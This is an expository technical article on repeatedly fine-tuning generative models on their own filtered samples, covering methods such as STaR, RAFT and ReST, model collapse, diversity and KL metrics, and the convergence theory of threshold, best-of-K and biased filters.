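# Repeatedly fine-tuning generative models on their own filtered outputs: effects on quality, diversity and safety, and when to stop

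## What does it mean to retrain a model on its own filtered outputs?

A generative model produces new images, text or other data resembling the data it learned from. Developers usually improve one by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of chosen examples. People can supply these examples by writing good answers or picking good pictures, but the model can also generate them itself. In that case, the model produces many samples, a filter removes the poor ones, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the rest. The improved model then produces the next batch, and the process repeats until the model stops improving.

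A round is one pass of generating samples, filtering them and fine-tuning the model on those that remain. The loop is the sequence of rounds, each starting from the model the previous round produced. The filter selects which samples to keep. It can be a classifier, a reward model (a network that gives each sample a numerical score, the reward), a program, a person or the model itself. The pass rate is the share of samples the filter keeps.

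### One round, step by step

For a text-to-image model, a round begins with a list of prompts, such as "a red bicycle leaning against a blue door". The model starts each picture from random noise, so the developer can generate several different pictures from the same prompt; *DreamSync* (2023) generates eight. The filter then scores each picture, for example by checking whether the bicycle is red and whether the picture looks good. Each picture that passes is paired with its prompt as a training example, and fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce similar pictures for that prompt.

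The language-model version differs mainly in the filter. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) started with 7,500 mathematics problems and had Google's PaLM 2 models write 32 solutions to each. A program discarded solutions whose final answers did not match the answer key. It kept at most ten solutions per problem so that easy problems, which yield many correct solutions, would not crowd out the hard ones. For each programming task, the model wrote 64 candidate solutions, and the filter ran them against test cases.

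Retraining a model on its own filtered outputs is attractive because nobody has to write the target outputs. Someone still has to provide prompts and a filter, but judging an output is often easier than producing one. Checking a number against an answer key takes no mathematical skill, and a person who cannot draw can still see whether a picture shows a green bicycle. The model can therefore generate several samples per prompt, and the filter selects the good ones for training. If the model gets a prompt right with probability δ, then K independent samples contain at least one good one with probability 1 − (1 − δ)^K. At δ = 0.1 and K = 8, that is 57 per cent. At δ = 0, it is zero for any K, so the model learns nothing from that prompt. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) addressed this limit by showing the model the correct answer, asking for reasoning that leads to it, and training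 on that reasoning as if there had been no hint.

A developer could also leave the weights unchanged and return the best of n samples to the user. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes this practice, called best-of-n sampling, as the simplest use of a reward model. However, it requires n generations for every request. Fine-tuning the model on the selected samples provides part of the same benefit with only one generation per request.

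### Where the method comes from

Retraining a model on its own filtered outputs descends from self-training, in which a classifier labels unlabeled data and then trains on those labels. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, trace self-training to a 1965 paper by Scudder. Expert iteration, from 2017, alternated between searching for better actions and training a model to imitate them, and STaR applied the idea to the written reasoning of language models. Several variants followed in 2023. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning used a single round of filtering and training on school mathematics. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, applied repeated selection to a chat model and an image generator. ReST applied it to machine translation, and Singh and colleagues then simplified ReST for problems with checkable answers. In *On-Policy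 Self-Training* (2026), the model does more of the cycle itself, with a running average of its past weights both writing new problems and checking them.

### The choices that decide the outcome

A threshold filter keeps every sample that scores above a fixed value. As the model improves, more samples pass, so the filter removes less and the training set comes to resemble what the model already produces. Gulcehre and colleagues counter this by fine-tuning several times on each batch and raising the threshold each time (0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and upwards, on a scale from 0 to 1), although each increase leaves a smaller training set.

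Relative selection keeps the best of several samples for each prompt. Dong and colleagues use 8, 16 or 32. Such a filter never runs out of examples, but it keeps the best sample even when all of them are bad. For rewards bounded by B, the best of K samples beats the average by at most √((B²/2) log K), so going from 8 samples to 32 raises this limit by only 29 per cent. Some filters are hybrids. For example, *CRAFT* (2026) keeps images from a rewritten prompt only if the rewritten prompt produced a higher reward than the original.

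Each of these filters discards information about *how* good the surviving samples are, which can affect the results of training. *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (2026) reports fine-tuning an image model on the 57.1 per cent of 357,300 samples that scored at least 0.5, all with equal weight. Weighting the samples by their reward gave better results on every benchmark in the comparison.

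A model's outputs can be filtered by the model itself or by an external judge that adds information the model lacks, such as an answer key or a reward model trained on human preferences. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2023) trained a 540-billion-parameter model on the answers its own samples most often agreed on. Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 74.4 to 82.1 per cent without any correct answers to check against. However, a model that judges itself can make the same mistakes in judging as in generating, and the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the loop may then amplify systematic biases. A compromise is to have the model write the exercises and get the answers from a source that can't make the same mistakes. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) uses a code interpreter for this.

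**Which weights to fine-tune.** In each round, the developer can fine-tune either the last round's weights or the original ones on the new samples. Restarting from the original weights stops small changes from accumulating, but the loop continues because the latest model still generates the data. Zelikman and colleagues restart to avoid overfitting. Singh and colleagues compared the two options on programming tasks and found similar scores on the tasks they trained for, but restarting did substantially better on HumanEval, a programming test outside the training set. Researchers also use restarting as an experimental control. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) returns to the same base model in every round, so any decay must have been passed on through the data.

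**What happens to old data.** Each round can replace the previous training set, add to it, or mix in reference data, meaning real data or samples from the original model. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write the mixture in round t as

$$\mathcal{D}_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,\mathcal{D}_0 + \lambda_t\, p_{\theta_t},$$

where D₀ is the human data, p with subscript θₜ is the current model's output, and λₜ is the synthetic share. Pure replacement sets λ to 1.

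The best-known methods combine these choices differently.

| Method | The filter keeps | Judge | Fine-tuning starts from | Training set in each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR (Zelikman and colleagues) | reasoning with a correct answer | answer key | original weights | new samples |
| RAFT (Dong and colleagues) | best of K | reward model | last weights | new samples |
| ReST (Gulcehre and colleagues) | scores above a rising threshold | reward model | last weights | new samples plus original data |
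| ReST-EM (Singh and colleagues) | correct solutions, at most ten per problem | answer key or test cases | original weights | new samples |

### Replacing or accumulating

Researchers have most closely studied how old data is treated, because this bears on collapse, a lasting loss of quality or diversity caused by training on generated data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argued that collapse comes from throwing the old data away. In *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024), Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues tested that claim in three more settings, from fitting bell curves to fine-tuning language models.

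Repeatedly fitting a normal distribution to samples from the previous fit shows the mechanism. Each round fits the distribution to the data and draws n new points from it. Every fit contains some random error, which the next fit can't separate from the true distribution. If the new points replace the old, the variance shrinks to zero and the mean drifts away from its original value. If they are added to the old, both settle. Kazdan and colleagues proved that, in one dimension, the expected variance then tends to the original variance times sin(π/√n)/(π/√n), which is 84 per cent of the original for 10 points per round and 98 per cent for 100.

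Their language experiment gave the same pattern. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, in sizes from 2 to 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 instruction-following examples, and then repeatedly on the models' own output. The error on real text rose from round to round when new output replaced the earlier data, but stayed stable when the data accumulated. It stayed stable even though accumulation keeps reducing the share of real data, to one tenth after nine rounds if the batches are equal. Because accumulation makes the training set grow without end, they also tried drawing a fixed-size subset from the growing pool. The error then rose further than under full accumulation but usually levelled off.

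In that last case, error stays permanently higher, so the loss of quality is lasting but bounded. Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition. Kazdan and colleagues use the word only when a model becomes useless, and conclude that even the fixed-size version avoids it. Xie and Hu use it for any degradation that builds up over the rounds, and write that a small proportion of synthetic data can be enough to cause it.

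None of the loops in this comparison filtered for quality, so applying the result to filtered loops is an inference. Filtering could make the outcome better or worse, because it removes errors that would otherwise accumulate but also unusual samples that would have kept the distribution wide.

Sampling error can also keep a filtered loop from reaching the best achievable reward. *Spend Wisely* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) proves, under fairly mild assumptions, that a loop using the same number of selected samples, n, in every round has at least a one-in-four chance of falling short of that reward by a margin proportional to 1/√n. Increasing the number from round to round removes this limit.

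### How to measure what changes

*Quality.* For images the usual number is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. A pre-trained image classifier turns each real and each generated image into a list of features. The method fits a normal distribution to each of the two clouds of features and computes the distance between them from their means μ and covariances Σ (r for real, g for generated):

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

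A lower FID is better. FID rises both when images look wrong and when they look too much alike, and precision and recall measure these two problems separately. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the region of feature space that real images occupy, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the region that generated images occupy. A model that keeps generating the same flawless image of a cat has high precision and almost no recall. For language models, quality usually means accuracy on test problems or human ratings.

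Recall can measure diversity in images. For text, one simple measure is the number of distinct word sequences divided by the total number. Another is Self-BLEU, the overlap between each text and the others from the same model, which rises as the texts become more alike. *Break Step* (2026) adds embedding drift, the angle between the average text embedding now and at the start, though this also reflects changes in subject or style. For problems with checkable answers, diversity can be measured with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If pass@1 rises while pass@100 falls, the model has become more reliable on what it could already do but has lost some of its rarer solutions.

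*Distance from the starting point.* KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). For a new model p and the original model p₀ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}.$$

If a threshold filter keeps half of all samples and the model learns that half perfectly, every surviving output becomes twice as likely, and the new model's divergence from the original is log 2, or 0.69 nats. This number is small even though the model has lost half of what it could produce. As Dong and colleagues point out, the divergence in this direction heavily penalises new outputs that the original model would hardly ever have produced. It penalises lost outputs only lightly, so it is a poor way to detect falling diversity. Many training methods subtract a multiple of this divergence from the reward to keep the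 model close to the original. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) proves that fine-tuning on filtered samples already optimises a trade-off of this kind.

*Safety.* The unsafe rate is the share of outputs on a fixed set of prompts that an independent judge calls harmful. It means little alone, because a model that refuses everything scores zero. Testers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, using prompts that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a stuck computer process. Image generators more often over-sanitise, which means they answer a harmless request but remove legitimate material that resembles forbidden material. For example, they might add clothes to the figures in a copy of a classical nude. Counting refusals doesn't detect this, so testers have to check whether the picture contains what the prompt asked for.

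### When has improvement stopped?

Dong and colleagues consider a run finished once the reward has stayed at about the same level for three consecutive rounds. This took 10 to 12 rounds with 16 or 32 samples per prompt, and 15 to 18 rounds with 8. The reward has then reached a plateau, a stretch of rounds in which the measured gain is no larger than the measurement error. But the reward is also the score used to filter the outputs, and a measure that had no part in choosing the training data can level off at a different time or fall.

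Gulcehre and colleagues found that the filter's score and true quality diverged in translation. On one German–English benchmark, a second round of generating and filtering raised the filter's reward score by a further 5.3 points out of 100, but one round was best according to human ratings. When the filter's score rises while true quality falls, this is called overoptimisation, and it can't be detected from the filter's score alone.

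A flat score can also be misleading. Once nearly every sample clears a fixed threshold, the filter removes almost nothing, so a loop that replaces its data each round becomes nearly the same as the unfiltered loop in which Kazdan and colleagues measured collapse. Diversity would probably fall in such a loop even while the score stayed flat, though their experiments did not test that case.

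## Where does the loop lead if the filter measures exactly what is wanted?

Suppose the filter scores exactly the quality the developer wants. Suppose also that fine-tuning works perfectly, so the new model produces each output as often as it occurs among the samples the filter kept. Each round then changes only how often each output appears, and we can calculate where the loop leads. The result depends mainly on whether the filter compares samples with a fixed standard or with one another.

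### A threshold filter changes the model once

Write p₀(x) for the probability that the original model produces output x, and A for the set of outputs that pass the filter. After one round,

$$p_1(x)=\frac{p_0(x)}{P_0(A)}\ \text{ if } x\in A,\qquad p_1(x)=0\ \text{ otherwise,}$$

where P₀(A) is the pass rate. If the pass rate is 20 per cent, every passing output becomes five times as likely. A superb picture and one that barely passes gain the same factor, so the model doesn't come to prefer the superb one. In the second round every sample passes. The training set is then a copy of what the model already produces, and the model stops changing.

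In real loops with threshold filters, the model keeps changing after the first round, partly because learning is imperfect. If each round of fine-tuning removes only half of the failures, a pass rate of 20 per cent rises to 60, 80 and 90 per cent over three rounds. Perfect learning would reach 100 per cent in one round. Sampling error also changes the model, and continues to do so after the failures have gone. Bertrand, Ferbach and colleagues show in *Some Challenges around Retraining Generative Models on Their Own Data* that when a normal distribution is repeatedly refitted to its own samples, its expected spread falls by at least a fixed fraction per round. The spread halves in about 25 rounds with 10 samples per round, and in about 275 rounds with 100.

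If the threshold rises from step to step, as in Gulcehre and colleagues' method, the filter again has outputs to remove. Under perfect learning, a series of rising thresholds still ends exactly where one round at the highest threshold would. Going in steps needs fewer samples. If one output in a thousand clears the final threshold, filtering directly takes about 1,000 samples per training example. Three steps that each pass a tenth of the samples take about 10 per example at each step.

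All this assumes that the filter always treats the same output the same way. A person might accept a good picture 90 per cent of the time and a mediocre one 60 per cent of the time. Each round then multiplies the ratio of good pictures to mediocre ones by 1.5, and five rounds multiply it by 7.6. An inconsistent threshold filter therefore keeps improving the model for longer than a consistent one, but it lets more poor samples through at the start.

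### Relative selection compounds

Keeping the best of K samples continues to change the model for as long as its outputs differ in reward. To see how fast, give each output a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the original model's outputs that are no better than it. One sample from the original model has rank u or lower with probability u. The best of K samples has rank u or lower only if all K do, which has probability u^K. A model trained on these winners has the same probabilities, so the best of K of its own samples has rank u or lower with probability (u^K)^K. After T rounds,

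$$P(\text{rank}\le u)=u^{K^T},$$

which is the distribution of the best of K^T samples from the original model. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, use this identity to train language models with a small K over many rounds.

Three rounds of best-of-4 are thus equivalent to one round of best-of-64:

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent to best of | Percentile of the median output among the original outputs | Chance of beating a random original output | KL divergence from the original (nats) |
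|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 84 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 16 | 96 | 94% | 1.84 |
| 3 | 64 | 99 | 98.5% | 3.17 |

The fourth column is n/(n+1), where n is the number in the second column, and the last is log n − (n−1)/n. Each further round adds about log 4, or 1.4 nats, of divergence, but a fourth round would raise the chance of beating the original by only about one percentage point. Even with a perfect filter, later rounds therefore move the model as far as earlier ones but improve it less.

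Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the divergence formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, the formula increases without limit, but the actual divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, which is its value when the model always produces the better output. The formula is accurate when the same output rarely appears twice among the n samples. For n = 64, the error is below 0.01 nats if no single output has a probability above one in a million. The formula therefore suits long texts and images, but overstates the change for short answers.

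The divergence is much larger in the other direction, which heavily penalises lost outputs. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of n − 1 − log n for this direction. For n = 64 that is 58.8 nats, against 3.2 in the usual direction, because the probability of the worse half of the original outputs has fallen from 0.5 to about 5 × 10⁻²⁰.

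Repeating the rounds also saves samples. Three rounds of best-of-4 need 12 samples for each training example kept in a round, whereas best-of-64 needs 64. Sessa and colleagues compared the two approaches on news summarisation. When they trained once towards the best of 4, 8 or 16, the reward levelled off, sooner for smaller numbers. When they repeated best-of-2 or best-of-4, updating the model that supplied the samples every 1,000 training steps, the reward kept rising. Both approaches reached about the same reward at any given distance from the original model, so repetition raised the reward by moving the model further from the original. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) likewise concludes that a single round can make the model only as good as best-of-N from the original.

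Sessa and colleagues assume that no two outputs have the same reward, or that a fixed rule breaks ties. Such a rule is harmless in one round, but over many rounds its effect compounds like that of any other preference. For example, a program that always keeps the shorter of two equally good answers will eventually leave only the shortest. Breaking ties at random avoids this under perfect learning.

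### When the filter chooses by chance

People do not reliably pick the best of several samples. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) models a less strict kind of selection. Its example is the image generator Midjourney, which shows four pictures for each prompt and lets the user choose one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures, and later models can train on them.

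In the K-choice model, the current model produces K independent samples, and the user picks sample xₖ with probability

$$P(\text{pick }x_k)=\frac{w(x_k)}{w(x_1)+\dots+w(x_K)},$$

where r is the reward and each sample's weight w is e raised to the power of its reward. With two samples whose rewards differ by one unit, the better one wins 73 per cent of the time. With equal rewards, each wins half the time.

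A perfect learner reproduces the distribution of the winners. An output x can win from any of the K positions, and its chance of winning depends on which K − 1 rivals the model happens to produce. Averaging over the rivals gives the update

$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,H_t(x),\qquad H_t(x)=K\cdot\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{w(x)}{w(x)+w(y_1)+\dots+w(y_{K-1})}\right],$$

where y₁, y₂ and so on are the rivals. The factor H is higher for outputs with higher reward, and its average over the model's outputs is 1. It is never more than K, so no output can become more than K times as likely in one round. A picture that the original model produces once in a billion samples would need at least 15 rounds of K = 4 to become common. An output with probability zero stays at zero, however good it would be.

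As K grows, the rivals' average settles down and H approaches e^r(x) divided by the model's current average of e^r. After t rounds the distribution is then proportional to

$$p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}.$$

Preference training has a solution of the same form. It usually looks for the distribution π with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_0),$$

where β, the regularisation, is the weight of the divergence penalty. The best distribution is proportional to p₀(x)e^{r(x)/β}. With many candidates per choice, t rounds therefore give the same result as preference training with β = 1/t. Ten rounds correspond to a penalty of 0.1. The developer never chose that penalty and may not know that it falls with each round.

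Strict best-of-K relaxes the penalty much faster. Sessa and colleagues showed that it is equivalent to preference training with a penalty weight of β = 1/(K−1), if the reward is essentially the logarithm of an output's rank. Over three rounds of best-of-4, β is therefore 1/3, 1/15 and 1/63, compared with 1, 1/2 and 1/3 in the model of Ferbach and colleagues. The rewards are on different scales, so only how fast β falls can be compared, not its values.

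### Why the gains run out

If a model produces two classes of picture equally often and one class has a reward one unit higher, each round with many candidates per choice multiplies the odds of the better class by e (2.72). Its share rises from 50 per cent to 73, 88 and 95 per cent over three rounds. With only two candidates per choice, it rises to 62, 72 and 82 per cent. Strict best-of-4, which always keeps the candidate with the highest reward, would reach 94 per cent in one round.

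Lemma 2.2 in the paper explains why the steps become smaller. If r* is the highest reward the original model can reach, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^{r}]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_t[e^{r}]+\frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}.$$

The guaranteed gain in each round is proportional to the variance of the exponentiated reward, which reflects how much the model's current outputs still differ in quality. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) gives a sharper result for large K, where the gain is the variance divided by the current mean. In the two-class example, with rewards of 0 and 1, the result is as follows.

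| Rounds completed | Share of the better class | Mean of e^r | Variance of e^r | Gain in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.86 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.26 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 88% | 2.51 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 95% | 2.64 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

Improvement stops because selection has used up the variation in reward. The filter still works as well as it did in the first round, but nearly all the samples it chooses between are equally good. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the variance of the reward falls to zero in the long run, and that selection leaves a distribution unchanged only if all its outputs have the same reward. This also applies to a model whose outputs are all equally bad, so a reward that has stopped rising doesn't prove that the model is good.

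The variance can rise before it falls. Suppose the better class makes up only 1 per cent of the original outputs. With many candidates, its share rises to 2.7, 6.9, 17, 36 and 60 per cent over five rounds. The gains grow for several rounds before they shrink, because there is little variation while good outputs are rare. A small first gain can therefore be followed by much larger ones. Here the first gain is only 1.7 percentage points, so a test with an error of two points could miss it.

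### What remains at the end

If the original model gives the highest reward r* a positive probability, the loop converges to

$$p_*(x)=\frac{p_0(x)}{P_0(r=r_*)}\ \text{ if } r(x)=r_*,\qquad p_*(x)=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

This is the original distribution restricted to its best outputs. Because H depends only on the reward, those outputs keep their original relative proportions. In the two-class example, every picture of the better class remains, and those that were more common at the start are still more common.

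How much variety survives depends on how finely the reward distinguishes between outputs. A program that marks answers right or wrong keeps every right answer, but a score with many decimal places may have a single highest-scoring picture for each prompt, and the loop then converges to that picture. In an experiment with points drawn from eight clusters, Ferbach and colleagues rewarded closeness to the centre of one cluster, but gave every point within a distance of 1 of it the same top reward so that the model would not shrink to a single point. In their experiments on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, the outputs similarly concentrated on one class of object.

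Such a loop can lose nearly all its diversity even when the filter measures quality perfectly, because the reward is computed for each picture separately, while diversity is a property of the whole collection. If a developer wants pictures that are both good and varied, even accurate scores for single pictures capture only part of that goal.

The filter also treats each prompt separately. Zhao and colleagues note that their results hold within each prompt, and the developer decides how often each prompt occurs. A text-to-image model in such a loop would still generate both bicycles and cats, but its bicycles would come to look alike.

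### What reference data changes

Mixing reference data into every training set prevents the model from converging on the highest-scoring outputs alone. If the training set contains λ selected samples for every reference sample, the update becomes

$$p_{t+1}(x)=\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)+\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,p_t(x)H_t(x).$$

Here λ is a ratio, so the generated share of the training set is λ/(1+λ). At λ = 0.25 that share is 20 per cent.

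Ferbach and colleagues first treat the loop without a filter. The best model of the real data is then a fixed point, meaning that retraining leaves it unchanged. They prove that the loop converges to this model if it starts close enough and the model fits the real data well enough for the chosen λ. Selection removes this fixed point because it moves the model towards high rewards in every round, while the reference data pulls it back.

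Two theorems set limits to the result when the loop starts from the reference distribution. By Theorem 2.3, the reward still rises. In every later round,

$$\mathbb{E}_t[e^{r}]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^{r}]+\frac{\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^3}\,\frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}.$$

By Theorem 2.4, the model stays within a fixed distance of the reference distribution if λ is below 1/(K−1):

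$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}})\ \le\ -\log\bigl(1-\lambda(K-1)\bigr).$$

The proof uses the bound H ≤ K. Suppose no output is more than M times as likely as in the reference distribution. After the next round, each output is at most 1/(1+λ) + λKM/(1+λ) times as likely as in the reference distribution. This is no larger than M if M = 1/(1−λ(K−1)), so that limit holds in every round, and log M bounds the divergence.

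For four candidates and λ = 0.25, M is 4 and the divergence is at most log 4, or 1.39 nats, however long the loop runs. The actual divergence in the two-class example is far smaller, about 0.004 nats, with the better class settling at 54 per cent. The mean of e^r rises by 0.07, while the guaranteed rise is 0.03. The theorems' bounds hold, but they predict the outcome poorly. At this mixture, the loop loses most of the possible improvement.

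The condition on λ is also demanding. It requires the generated share to be below 1/K, which is 25 per cent for four candidates and about 3 per cent for 32. Above that, Theorem 2.4 gives no guarantee, though the loop may still be stable.

A simpler limit, more informative about diversity, holds for every λ and K. Each training set contains the whole reference distribution with weight 1/(1+λ), so under perfect learning no output can fall below that fraction of its reference probability. At λ = 0.25, every output keeps at least 80 per cent of its reference probability, and the divergence in the direction that penalises lost outputs is at most log 1.25, or 0.22 nats. The limit protects poor outputs as much as unusual good ones, unless the developer also filters the reference data.

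Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, calculate where the loop settles when K is large. With η for the generated share and the reward held fixed, the final distribution is

$$p(x)=(1-\eta)\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,\frac{Z}{Z-\eta\,e^{r(x)}},$$

where Z is the average of e^r under that same final distribution. In the two-class example, the better class ends at 55 per cent when a fifth of the training data is generated, 67 per cent when half is, and 92 per cent when nine tenths is. Only with no reference data at all does it reach 100 per cent. The developer can thus choose a point between variety and reward by setting the mixture.

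Theorem 2.4 shows only that the model stays near the reference distribution. Zhao and colleagues proved that, under the same condition, it also converges. Each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most K times the generated share, which is 0.8 for four candidates and 20 per cent generated data. They leave the question open for larger generated shares. With infinitely many candidates, they prove convergence for any positive share of reference data, provided that the reference distribution includes some outputs with the highest reward. This suggests that the strict limit on the generated share for finite K may come from the method of proof rather than from the loop itself.

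Reference data also protects against small errors in the reward. Zhao and colleagues show that without it, an arbitrarily small error can lead the loop to a final distribution that has no outputs in common with the correct one. For example, if two pictures are almost equally good, a tiny error can determine which one survives. With four candidates and 20 per cent generated data, an error of at most 0.1 in the reward can move at most 10 per cent of the probability. If errors are larger or systematic, the reference data only limits how far the loop goes in the wrong direction.

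### What the assumptions leave out

The theory's largest assumption is that the model learns perfectly from unlimited data. In a real round, a rare output may by chance not be sampled, and the model can then lose it even if it has the highest reward. A real network also generalises. After training on good pictures of bicycles, it may draw better ones than it ever has, or make new mistakes. The theory rules out both, so its claim that the loop cannot exceed r* applies only to selection, not to what a trained network can do.

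The theorems also assume one fixed reward. Zhao and colleagues find that if raters disagree at random around a common reward, the loop without reference data still converges to the outputs with the highest common reward. Lasting conflicts between several rewards are harder to analyse. Preferences may also change because people see what the model produces. Wei and colleagues let users' preferences drift towards the model's average output and found that the starting point then determines the outcome. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, when users initially preferred aeroplanes, more than 95 per cent of the model's images were aeroplanes after 20 rounds, and when users initially preferred cats, most were cats.

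Mixing in 90 per cent reference data kept the classes nearly equal from both starting points. The theorem that the outcome no longer depends on the starting point applies only if generated data makes up a far smaller share of the mixture, less than one part in ten billion at the strength of preference used in the experiment. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the theorem for what a practical mixture does, though it covers only 20 rounds.

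The theory covers a single model that trains on its own outputs, but *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) studies two models that also train on each other's selected images. The first model's users prefer warm colours and the second's prefer cool ones. Increasing the share of selected images in the first model's training made both models' pictures turn warm sooner. The first model's reward rose and the second's fell. Selection that matches one group's preferences exactly can therefore make another group's model worse.

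## What happens when the filter is wrong?

No real filter measures exactly the quality a developer wants. A classifier reflects the gaps in its training data, and human raters have their own tastes. Random errors mostly slow improvement, but a consistent bias pushes the model further in the same direction each round.

### A biased filter can still help at first

In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed a filter that only accepts or rejects each sample. In the simplest version, the model estimates one number, such as the average brightness of a certain kind of picture. Real measurements scatter around the true average μ with standard deviation σ. The model averages n₀ of them, which gives an expected squared error of σ²/n₀. It then generates new values around its estimate with the same standard deviation. The filter keeps the values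 between two limits, and their average becomes the new estimate.

Suppose the midpoint between the limits is μ and the model's estimate is too high. The generated values are then too high on average, so the filter rejects more of them at the upper end than at the lower end, and the average of the rest is closer to μ. The filter has added information that the real measurements lacked. If the midpoint is not μ, the filter still pulls the estimate towards the midpoint, which is now the wrong value.

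With n₁ values kept, the error after one round is approximately

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}(\bar X_1-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}\approx\frac{m_2}{n_1}+m_1^2+\frac{m_2^2+m_1m_3}{n_0}.$$

Here m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the mean, variance and third central moment of a standard normal distribution cut off at the filter's limits. The term with n₁ is sampling noise, which disappears if the model generates enough values. The bias, m₁², is zero when the midpoint is at μ, and the last term is what remains of the original error. Because m₂ is always below 1, an unbiased filter with enough generated values gives a smaller error than the real data alone. If the filter keeps values within one standard deviation of μ, m₂ is 0.29, and a single round reduces the squared error to about 8 per cent of the original. A biased filter also removes noise but adds m₁², so one round helps only if the noise removed is greater than m₁².

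### Many rounds lead to the filter's own centre

Each further round moves the estimate closer to the filter's midpoint. With limits one standard deviation either side of the midpoint, a round closes about 71 per cent of the gap. Limits half as wide close 92 per cent, and limits twice as wide close 23 per cent. Narrower limits therefore move the estimate faster, but it ends up at the midpoint with all three filters.

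Yi and colleagues prove the same for linear regression, where the model estimates p coefficients θ and the filter accepts data points that fit a range of coefficients centred on θ_c. If D_k is the expected squared distance between the model's coefficients and θ_c after k rounds, then

$$D_{k+1}\ \le\ \rho^2 D_k+\frac{\rho\,p\,\sigma^2}{n_k}.$$

The factor ρ is below 1, so the effect of the initial distance from θ_c shrinks toward zero over the rounds. The last term is sampling noise, which vanishes if the number of samples kept, n_k, grows without limit. The true coefficients do not appear in the bound.

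The table below gives errors for the one-number version when the model starts from 100 real measurements. The filter's limits are one standard deviation on either side of its midpoint, and the number of generated values is unlimited. Errors are squared, in units of σ², and multiplied by 1,000.

| Distance of the midpoint from the truth | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
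| 0 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 0.08σ | 10 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| 0.12σ | 10 | 8.1 | 12.1 | 13.7 | 14.4 |
| 0.20σ | 10 | 20.9 | 33.6 | 38.1 | 40 |

Yi and colleagues distinguish three cases. An unbiased filter improves the model in every round. A mildly biased one improves it at first, but the gains then level off or reverse, because the first round removes most of the noise while the bias keeps growing towards its full size. With a midpoint 0.12σ from the truth, the model is better than at the start after one round and worse after two. A strongly biased filter makes the model worse, in this example from the first round.

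In the long run, the loop improves this model only if the filter's bias is smaller than the starting model's typical error, which is 0.1σ for 100 measurements. The same filter can therefore improve an inaccurate model but make a more accurate one worse.

If a model learns perfectly, a threshold filter changes it only once. The model here can only produce a normal distribution with a fixed spread, so in every round it again generates values outside the limits and the filter removes them. A real network probably falls between these two cases.

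A filter with only one limit has no midpoint. Yi and colleagues prove that if it rejects only values that are too high, the estimate drifts downwards without bound. By the same logic, if a filter rejects only overlong answers, the model's answers could keep getting shorter even after they are all short enough to pass, though more and more slowly.

### Tests on digits and news summaries

Simulated regressions matched the theory, including when Yi and colleagues changed the shape of the filter's range. They then tested a small image generator on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, starting from only 500 real images. The filter was a classifier trained to tell real digits from generated ones, and it kept the top 10 per cent of samples for each digit. Selecting samples separately for each digit kept the easy digits from dominating the training set.

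With a filter trained on 60,000 real images, the FID improved quickly and then levelled off, reaching 21.17 after 40 rounds. The same type of generator trained directly on all 60,000 images scored 17.56. The loop thus gave the generator much of the benefit of images that only the filter had been trained on. With filters trained on fewer images, quality levelled off earlier or even declined, and without any filter the images degraded severely. When the generator started from all 60,000 images, filtering prevented collapse but no longer improved the FID. This fits the theory, since the filter had not been trained on any images that the generator lacked.

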